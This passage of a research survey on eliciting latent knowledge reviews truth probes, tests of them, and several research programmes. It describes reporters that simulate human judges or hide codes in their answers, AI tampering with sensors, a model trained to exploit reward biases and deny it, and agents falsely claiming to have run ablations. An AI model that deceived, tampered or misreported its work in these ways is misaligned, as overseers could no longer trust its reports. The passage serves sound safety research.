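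Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero is less closely connected to truth probes than it appears. They used puzzles because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share no language. AlphaZero has no sentences, such as "Black's king is safe", for a truth probe to classify. Like the image models in the weak-to-strong experiments, it also has no representation of what a human judge would conclude, so experiments on it can't show whether a probe would detect that instead of the truth.

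In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tested whether language models could describe what distinguishes positions that arise after Stockfish's best move from those that arise after a weaker one. They gave eight models sets of both kinds of position. Each model had to write a rule, as a short program, that returned "true" for the first kind and "false" for the second. The researchers then applied the rule to unseen positions, including near misses that began with the best move but contained a later mistake. The rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any group of positions.

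The eight models averaged 0.079 when asked directly, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.031. One of Fable 5's rules checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true of every near miss. Testing candidate rules against 200,000 other positions and keeping the useful ones raised the average to 0.235 and Fable 5's score to 0.296. Fifteen titled players preferred the resulting explanations in 59.9% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. Even the improved method uses Stockfish's evaluations rather than its activations, so it describes which positions the engine rates highly but not how it arrives at those ratings.

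Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model with AlphaZero's skill could coin a word for a new concept and teach it in conversation. They acknowledge that this relies on the model cooperating. A truth probe is supposed to work even if the model doesn't cooperate.

### Proteins, cells and blood samples

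Like AlphaZero, scientific models learn from data other than human opinion, such as protein sequences or gene activity. Most studies of their internals find things that biologists already knew. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention links in protein models connect amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. (Attention lets a model use one part of its input while processing another.) Such checks are agreement questions because they use known structures as labels.

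A few studies report candidates for new knowledge. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* identifies previously uncharacterised amino acids that may stabilise nanobodies, a type of small antibody. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) lists 29,864 relationships between groups of genes as new, about 80% of those it could annotate. "New" here means that the groups share fewer than three genes in reference databases. People have no view on these relationships, and nobody will know how many are right until someone runs the experiments.

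There is reason to expect many to be wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) concludes that attention patterns in these models reflect which genes tend to be active together and add no distinct information about which genes control which. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, cite a starker case, in which models predicted planetary orbits accurately but probes found no sign that they had learned Newton's mechanics. They conclude that interpretability results describe the model, not the world. The orbit result means that a model's superhuman predictions don't guarantee that it contains the answer we want to elicit.

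The medical case comes closest to a test whose results can be checked independently. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, on Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads DNA fragments in blood. A classifier built on Pleiades had learned to detect Alzheimer's disease. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, a chemical tag on DNA, and Goodfire expected methylation to drive the predictions.

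Probes could not decide the matter, because they read both the methylation and the length of each fragment accurately from the model's last layer. Goodfire therefore split the activations into separate features and calculated how much each contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine followed fragment length. Goodfire then trained simple classifiers on one kind of information at a time and tried them on 25 people from a different study:

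| Information used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Length, methylation and cell types together | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The model relied on a different signal from the one experts expected, and results in new patients favoured the model's signal. But the intervals overlap heavily, and Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect a quirk of how the samples were collected. Pleiades also contains no more information than AlphaZero about what doctors believe.

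### Problems that language models solved first

Language models represent what people believe, and in 2026 they have begun to settle questions that people could not. On November 24 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed verification in Lean, a proof checker. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

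Language models have also settled many less famous problems. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested them on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The models settled 147 with a budget of $50 per attempt. On a random subset of 100, the best model settled 44% with a budget of $200. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, so in many cases people had no firm opinion for the model to contradict.

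Historical ciphers are similar. AFP (October 2026), in *'Mixed feelings'*, reports that the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Before that, people had no reading of the letter, not even a wrong one.

In forecasting, people do hold opinions, often as explicit probabilities, and the outcomes eventually become known. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The bots therefore know about as much as the best people overall, though they may well know more on particular questions.

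No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on a language model, recorded the probe's outputs on questions that people could not yet answer, and checked them once the answers were known. Wen and colleagues' blog-post task came close because the model did better than the annotators, but the bloggers already knew the answers.

The closest work on forecasting is *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and Boppana, 2026), which fitted probes to an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated forecasts, so events they rated at 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. When the researchers changed something in the input, the probes also predicted which way the forecast would move in 84% of cases, even where the model's written reasoning hid the influence. These results bear on whether the model reports its reasons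 honestly, but it is still unknown whether the probes agree with the model or with human forecasters when the two disagree.

### Whether the answer was there when someone asked

Researchers can't test a truth probe just by running it on the 147 settled conjectures and counting how often it is right, because solving a problem after long work is different from knowing the answer at the start. Someone asked whether 8,051 is prime usually doesn't know, but can find 83 × 97 in a few minutes with a pencil. A probe reads the activations at one moment, so if it reads them as the model finishes reading the question, it can't detect an answer that the model will only find hours later.

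Suppose a probe had classified the Hirsch conjecture as true in early November. It might have been tracking what mathematicians thought, or it might equally have been a perfect direct translator for a model that, trained on mathematicians' writing, also represented the conjecture as true until it found the disproof. The result would be the same either way, so it would not show which kind of probe this was.

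Evidence from smaller models suggests that probes trained on trivia transfer poorly to mathematics. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations after a question and before the first word of the answer, in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A linear probe trained on trivia predicted whether the model would answer correctly. It also worked on other factual datasets, but did poorly on questions that need mathematical reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) responds to this by probing during the reasoning instead of before it.

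By the end of its reasoning, the model has already written the answer, so a probe applied then may only be reading a copy from the text, as in Jayabahu's game with the secret bit. The knowledge is also no longer latent by then.

Sarfati and colleagues found that their model had largely fixed its forecast before it began to reason, and that a single pass over the question was enough to recover both the answer and the confidence. A large 2026 system that spends an hour reading the news may not work this way. But the finding suggests that a probe could plausibly detect knowledge that a model has absorbed from many scattered examples and can apply immediately, without a derivation.

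### A usable test

A fair test would use questions that people had wrong and that something other than human opinion later settled. It could run as follows:

1. Choose a model whose training data end on a known date. Fit the probe on agreement questions only, then freeze its weights, its layer and its cut-off.
2. Collect questions that the best-informed people were getting wrong on that date, and whose answers came afterwards from a proof checker, a game result, an experiment or the calendar.
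3. Add questions from the same fields on which those people turned out to be right. Otherwise a probe could do well by contradicting every received opinion.
4. Establish, without using the probe, that the model knew each answer in a single pass.
5. Record the probe's verdicts and score them.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that moving statements from plain text into a chat format left their truth probe's direction intact but shifted its scores up or down. Researchers who test in a new format would therefore have to reset the cut-off from the first step, using questions whose answers everyone knows.

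No existing source of questions meets every requirement:

| Source | What settles the answer | What people believed before | Could the model know it in one pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures | a proof checker | a guess that it was true, or nothing | probably not |
| Chess positions | a much stronger engine | a master's judgment | yes, if the model plays well |
| Genetic variants | later clinical or laboratory evidence | a provisional classification | plausibly |
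| Forecasts | the date | a crowd's probability | often |
| Past errors, such as the aether | later science | what the era accepted | yes, but it has read the answer |

Forecasting has the best-developed test procedure. In an example from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), a model predicts whether the Trump administration will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model sees only news published by January 15, and a separate resolver determines the answer from later news. The same procedure would suit genetic variants, since laboratories revise their classifications as evidence comes in. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes a database of model predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, the public archive of such classifications. Someone could take the classifications as they stood on one date and check the predictions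 against later revisions.

Chess offers an unlimited supply of questions, but the model would also have to represent human judgment. A researcher could train one network both to play and to predict how masters assess positions, fit a probe on positions where the masters and a strong engine agree, and test it on positions where they differ. The network would be a quirky model with real superhuman knowledge, although the researcher would have deliberately trained the human simulator into it.

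### Twelve questions

The test needs surprisingly few questions. Suppose a probe departs from whatever it tracks one time in five, instead of one in twenty as in the earlier example. On questions that people had wrong, a probe that tracks the model's knowledge is then right 80% of the time, and one that tracks the consensus is right 20% of the time. Each right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the first kind, and each wrong answer a ratio of 1/4. With k right answers out of n,

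likelihood ratio = 4^(k − (n − k)) = 4^(2k − n)

Out of 12 questions, the first kind of probe, which tracks the model's knowledge, should get nine or ten right, and the second kind two or three. Nine right answers are 4⁶ = 4,096 times as likely from the first kind as from the second. The first kind has a 98% chance of getting at least seven right. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so a dozen questions about one family of drugs would be much weaker evidence than a dozen from different fields.

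A test needs more questions when people were undecided instead of wrong, as with most of the integer-sequence conjectures. On those, a probe that follows human belief would be guessing, as in Burns's 50/50 test, so the comparison is between 80% and 50% accuracy. About 52 such questions provide as much evidence, on average, as the original 12.

Everything so far assumes that the model knew every answer. If it didn't know one, it probably shared the consensus because it learned from the same texts. In that case, even a perfect reading of its knowledge gives the wrong answer. The next table shows how quickly this weakens the test. Its last column gives the number of questions that provide, on average, as much evidence as 12 questions whose answers the model knew.

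| Share of answers the model knew | Expected score if the probe tracks the model | Expected score if it tracks the consensus | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% | 12 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 45 |
| 25% | 35% | 20% | 164 |
| 10% | 26% | 20% | 948 |

A probe that scored 26% on a thousand hard questions would look like a failure, and few researchers would think of publishing the result as a success. So test questions whose answers the model demonstrably knew are scarce.

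It can be hard to demonstrate that a model knows more than people, even in forecasting. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 60% and a crowd gives it 50%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model's figure is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and if it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Even if the model is exactly right, it takes about 146 such questions on average to reach a ratio of 19. That would show only that the model knew more than the crowd, and the probe would still have to be tested.

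The simplest way to show that a model knows more than people do is to ask it questions with definite answers. If its one-word answers contradict the consensus, confidently and under many wordings, and later turn out to be right more often than chance would predict, the model presumably knew. Getting these answers doesn't require a probe, but the questions can still be used to test one. A researcher could fine-tune the model to state the consensus, as Mallen and colleagues trained theirs to repeat Bob's mistakes, and check whether the probe still finds the model's original answer.

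Actions can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state. If a model repeatedly calls chess positions lost and then plays the only winning move, it has the information and uses it, which satisfies ARC's informal criteria. If a model neither states the answer to a question nor acts on it in a way that people can check, the probe under test would be the only evidence that the model knows the answer.

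## Research programmes that work around the missing test

Researchers have no test of how a reporter behaves on questions that people get wrong, so they have based their research programmes on different guesses about it. ARC, for example, assumed the worst case.

### Assuming the worst

ARC's method needs no experiments. One person proposes a way to train the reporter, and another tries to describe a predictor for which that training would produce a human simulator. If such a predictor is conceivable, even an unlikely one, the proposal fails. ARC is betting that if nobody can think of such a predictor, the proposal would also work on a real model whose answers nobody can check.

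Penalties on a reporter's complexity and on its computing time both failed in this way. Many later counterexamples start from a predictor for which simulating a person is both simpler and faster than translating, so either penalty favours the simulator. A new proposal has to favour the translator even in that case.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for proposals in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 entries, and 56 of them shared $274,000. Some proposals started from two scenes with identical predicted footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes, while a direct translator gives different answers, so these proposals suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

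ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think it 95% likely that the diamond is there. The reporter works this out, then uses some meaningless detail of the predictor's state to choose between "yes" and "no" with those odds. Its answers vary, but they say nothing about the diamond. With invented numbers for the cost of each reporter and the reward for variety, where the lowest total wins:

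| Reporter | Complexity and time | Reward for variety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Direct translator | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Human simulator with a random seed | 12 | 25 | −13 |

The reward does beat the plain simulator, which is why the idea looks good at first.

A better proposal rewards answers only if they help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's activations. Random answers wouldn't help. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants responded by restricting the phrasing and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides its code in facts unconnected to anything else, such as events on the dark side of the Moon. This counterexample needs the extra pessimistic assumption that the reporter can do the encoding with little computation,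 so ARC gave these proposals full prizes.

One family of entries resembles what people would probably do with truth probes. These entries propose training a reporter for a weak predictor, for which translating is easy, and then updating it in small steps as the predictor improves. The hope is that each small update is easier to learn than a switch to simulating people. ARC's objection is that a predictor may develop a new way of representing the world, which at first contributes little to its predictions. The reporter would need a new part to translate it, and a part that simulates people may be easier to learn. The reporter would then translate the old representation and simulate people for the new one. A probe with a good record on a series of models could fail in the same way while still answering its old test questions correctly.

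Giving the human judge extra evidence doesn't remove the problem either. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano considers showing the judge readings from hidden sensors that the predictor never had to predict. The reporter might infer that these sensors exist, predict their readings too, and output what a person would conclude from the full set. Christiano claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

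The main weakness of ARC's counterexample approach as a guide to real models is that a counterexample shows only that a method has no guarantee, not that it will fail. The approach is also hard to connect with evidence. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, calls ELK sensible as philosophy but reports having trouble turning it into experiments on current models. By then ARC had moved to a different agenda, which tries to explain how networks compute their outputs.

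### When sensors disagree

Experiments are easier when the only question is whether an AI has tampered with the evidence. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) assumes that several measurements are reliable unless an AI tampers with them, and that people can recognise some situations without tampering. These situations form the trusted set. In the untrusted set, all the measurements may look good because the outcome is good (a real positive) or because the AI tampered with them (a fake positive). A detector has to tell the two apart without any correct labels from the untrusted set.

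They built four datasets:

| Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does a Python list still contain a diamond after some code has run? | the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, its printed description | code from 29 templates that cannot fool the measurements |
| Will the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | simple stories from a smaller set of prompts |
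| Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | whether an edited version contains positive emotion, predictions or a film reference | texts with a restricted set of conditions |
| Does a function do what its description says? | the results of test cases | functions of at most four lines |

In one fake positive from the first dataset, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. Other code has already changed how the vault reports shine and contents, so all three measurements come out positive.

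Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for the truth in its activations. Their most successful technique uses cases where the measurements disagree. For example, if the vault looks shiny but its description lacks a diamond, something like tampering has probably happened. They trained a probe to separate such cases from trusted ones, then tested whether it would also flag fake positives, where every measurement looks good.

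It beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, but no technique beat them on the fourth, function correctness. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamond data, writing in one place that four techniques come close to a probe trained on correct labels and in another that none does.

They consider tampering the most tractable kind of ELK problem, for two reasons. First, failed attempts may leave evidence, which provides labels near the cases that matter. Second, the measurements can agree either because the diamond is there or because someone tampered with them, and a predictor might compute these two cases differently.

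The first reason gets weaker as the AI gets better at tampering. Suppose the AI has to fool three sensors and fools each one independently 80% of the time. It fools all three in 51% of attempts and leaves a contradiction in 48%, which gives plenty of examples to learn from. At 99.9% per sensor, only about three attempts in a thousand leave a contradiction. Those few may also be a poor guide to fake positives, since a person would notice a contradiction too. A probe for "a person would see that something is wrong" would classify all the training cases correctly and then accept every fake positive as real.

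There are other reasons for doubt. Two of the datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves, so no model had learned to evade the detector. They have not found a definition of tampering precise enough to tell whether a new dataset has the structure they rely on. Their programme would be in serious trouble if capable models tampered in ways that either worked completely or left no trace.

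### Noticing that the model is doing something different

A detector could also flag answers that the model seems to produce in an unusual way, without determining whether they are true. People would then know which answers to distrust, but not what the right ones were. This approach assumes that a model computes its untrustworthy answers differently from its trustworthy ones, and that the difference shows up in its activations.

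Mallen and colleagues tried this on their quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. They ran a truth probe at every layer and collected the scores for each question in a list, x. From Alice's easy questions alone, they calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the layers' scores vary together. The measure of strangeness is the Mahalanobis distance:

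distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Suppose there are only two layers, and their scores on Alice's questions each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, with a correlation of 0.9. If both layers score 2, the distance is 1.0. If the first scores 2 and the second −2, the distance is 4.5, although neither score is unusual by itself. One would expect opposite scores like these when the middle of the network has worked out the right answer and the last layers are preparing Bob's.

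Without being given any examples from Bob, the best versions of the detector separated his hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. They did worse on three datasets, about capitals, authors and science questions, where the models hadn't clearly learned to behave differently for the two names. With one of the best probes, the AUROCs on these datasets were 0.90, 0.88 and 0.75.

The detector would also need a cut-off. Suppose honest answers have a distance of about 1 on easy questions and 3 on hard ones, while dishonest answers have a distance of about 4.5. The AUROC on hard questions is perfect, but a cut-off fitted to easy questions might be 2, which would flag every answer to a hard question, including the honest ones. Mallen and colleagues mention this difficulty, which would matter most for a superhuman model, because its honest reasoning about new questions may be very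 different from its reasoning about familiar ones.

It would be worse if the model worked as a human simulator throughout, because nothing would change when people go wrong and the detector would flag nothing. Demonstrating this in a capable model would count heavily against the programme. ARC's later work aims at a more demanding version, in which an explanation of why the model does well on trusted questions replaces the table of averages. An answer would then count as anomalous if that explanation didn't cover it.

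### Describing a better judge

A model that can predict what its judges will accept may also be able to predict what a much better judge would accept. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) put a description of the evaluator into each training prompt, so that the model learns to associate its rewards with that evaluator's faults. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. Harris and colleagues assume that accurately describing the flaws in our feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback.

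In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political texts labelled with one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then asked for responses under the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training. In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked people's one-digit sums. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and a reward equal to a "suggestibility" score, between 0.5 and 1.5, for approving one. The prompt gave this score as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% during training and was 0% in the test.

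| Condition | Even-handed political responses | False-positive rate on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

Correct labels clearly helped. But the political training left the model less even-handed than it was at the start, and the Claude model that graded responses was closely related to the one that wrote the training texts. On the sums, the model learned to use the labels in six of the nine training runs.

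The arithmetic experiment is also an easier test than it looks. Approving a wrong sum earned more reward than rejecting it only when s was above 1, which is half of the range. In the other half, the model earned more by being right. Averaged over the whole range, the two answers earned the same reward, so a model that couldn't see the labels had no reason to prefer either. With the labels, the model could identify the evaluators who rewarded accuracy and extend that pattern to 0%. The political texts were all biased, but in opposite directions, so the model could aim between them. When every labeller shares a misconception, the data contains no better judges to extrapolate from and no opposite errors to balance.

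The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in the prize contest: train a model on a sequence of ever more careful judges and hope that it continues the sequence to the truth. The model might instead continue to a judge slightly better than any in the data, who still misses some tampering. Numbering the judges doesn't reliably fix this, because a model asked about a judge who could never have existed may behave unpredictably. Harris and colleagues discuss the same worry and expect a model to take even a hypothetical description partly at face value, but they are uncertain and claim only to improve on ordinary training.

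A model would provide evidence against the method if, when asked to satisfy a judge who knows the answer, it gave the view of today's best experts despite knowing better. Neither experiment included a question on which the model knew better than those experts.

### Getting the model to report on itself

Researchers can also train a model to confess. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers, so training them can't make its ordinary answers worse. The researchers then switch the weights on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer with access to the model's internal states. This approach assumes that honest reporting, learned where someone can check it, carries over to where nobody can.

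Dietz and colleagues recognised that a persona trained on an outside reviewer's judgments might just learn to imitate the reviewer, which is the human simulator problem again. To avoid this, they gave the reviewer information that the text alone doesn't contain. The model answered each task twice, once after a neutral instruction and once after one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw both answers and knew which instruction each one followed.

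They tested the method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had deliberately corrupted. In training, it had learned that the system scoring its answers had certain odd biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that mention countries' populations. It had also learned to exploit these biases and deny doing so. The biases are fictional, so an outsider has no reason to look for them.

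| Reviewer | Corrupted answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The corrupted model, asked directly | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The honest persona, trained without examples about exploiting rewards | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The persona often named the fictional preference behind an answer. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-14B, it was 90.6% accurate on kinds of misbehaviour missing from its training, compared with 81.0% for linear probes.

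These figures are impressive, but Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use than in the test set, where half the answers were corrupted. If one answer in a hundred were corrupted, 10,000 answers would produce about 97 correct flags and 465 false ones. The persona may also have recognised the corrupted answers from their text, as an outsider with a list of the fictional preferences could, rather than from the computation that produced them. That would still be latent knowledge, since the model had been denying it, but it would be knowledge that someone had put into the model in writing.

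The persona was bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not represent an invented figure as false. If so, confession training can reveal what a model is hiding, but not whether the model knows a claim or the claim merely sounds right to it.

Related projects, including LatentQA and Activation Oracles, train a separate model, or reader, to describe activations in words. A reader can answer many questions, while a probe answers one. But someone has to supply the reader's training answers, so the aliasing problem returns, and a reader that is a language model can simulate a person much better than a linear probe can. A reader or persona that was accurate about everything its trainers could check, but gave the same answers as they did wherever they were later shown to be wrong, would refute the assumption behind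 this work.

### Explaining what the probe reads

Divergence questions would be less necessary if we understood how the model computes the number that a probe reads. When the labeller makes a mistake, the probe should agree with the model's own answer if the number comes from the part of the network that works out the sum, and with the reader's if it comes from a part that predicts what a reader would think. Researchers could in principle find out which is true using only agreement questions.

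Some people argue that ELK has no solution of its own and reduces to one of two larger projects. A reporter that must always state the truth has to discover it, which amounts to automating science. If the reporter only has to state what the model believes, it has to interpret the network, which amounts to automating interpretability. This second task is smaller and closer to ARC's direct translator. But if the reporter learns to interpret from human experts, it will also learn their systematic misreadings.

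People already use AI agents to do interpretability research. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how the bottleneck moved in 2025 from running experiments to checking whether the agents' work can be trusted. Some agents claimed to have run ablation studies, which switch off parts of a model to see what changes, when their code showed they had not. Relying on such agents to interpret a superhuman model would require them to report honestly, which is a milder form of the original problem.

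ARC is currently trying to make explanations checkable without anyone having to judge them. The central conjecture of this programme is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, another talk published by FAR.AI, describes it as the claim that whatever we can estimate by running a network on random inputs, we should be able to estimate at least as well by analysing the network's structure.

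For example, suppose a single artificial neuron outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this from 100 random inputs gives a typical error of 0.058, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 340,000 inputs. Calculating the average from what we know about the neuron takes far less computation than sampling. In a network of many layers, the inputs to later neurons no longer follow such a simple distribution, and the analysis gets much harder.

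AIcrowd, which is running a contest on this problem with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC's methods beat sampling on wide networks with random weights but break down as the networks get deeper. The goal is still to develop methods that work on trained networks. The contest offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

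Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates the programme's chances in *Returning to ARC*. He is confident that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which makes it easier to refute than most work on this problem.

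Success with random networks would still leave a difficulty. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the objection that an explanation has to cover scheming, where a model hides its aims, without also covering every other detail that makes no difference to the model's performance in training. The distinction between tracking the truth and tracking the labeller poses the same problem. In a 2026 reply, someone who had returned to ARC described its answers to such questions as much clearer and bolder than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting.

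### Waiting until models force the issue

The remaining option is to wait until a model visibly withholds something people need to know. There is a reasonable case for this. Current models state most of what researchers have managed to extract from them, and on Villuri's logic task the probe's advantage over the model's output shrank as the models grew. Training models on questions people understand and then simply asking them may keep working for a long time. Waiting would also give researchers more questions that were settled after a model's training ended, and they can test old models on these as long as someone keeps the weights. AI systems are also getting better at doing this research.

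Christiano's views lend the case some support. He guesses there is only a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI. He also thinks most alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and only a little into fundamentally new methods.

His argument against waiting is about the worse case, in which he expects any delay people can secure to last months or years, not decades, and immediate threats to take up most of their attention. AI advice might be polished but unreliable, and people might not be able to evaluate new ideas quickly enough to use them. He also doesn't expect the failures to be very instructive. In his view, nothing conceptually new has to happen between a model that hacks a company to get a reward and one that tries to take over a government.

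Researchers studying latent knowledge may have no visible failure to wait for, because a probe that repeats the experts' mistake passes every check those experts can make. A model that attacks a computer system, by contrast, leaves logs and victims.
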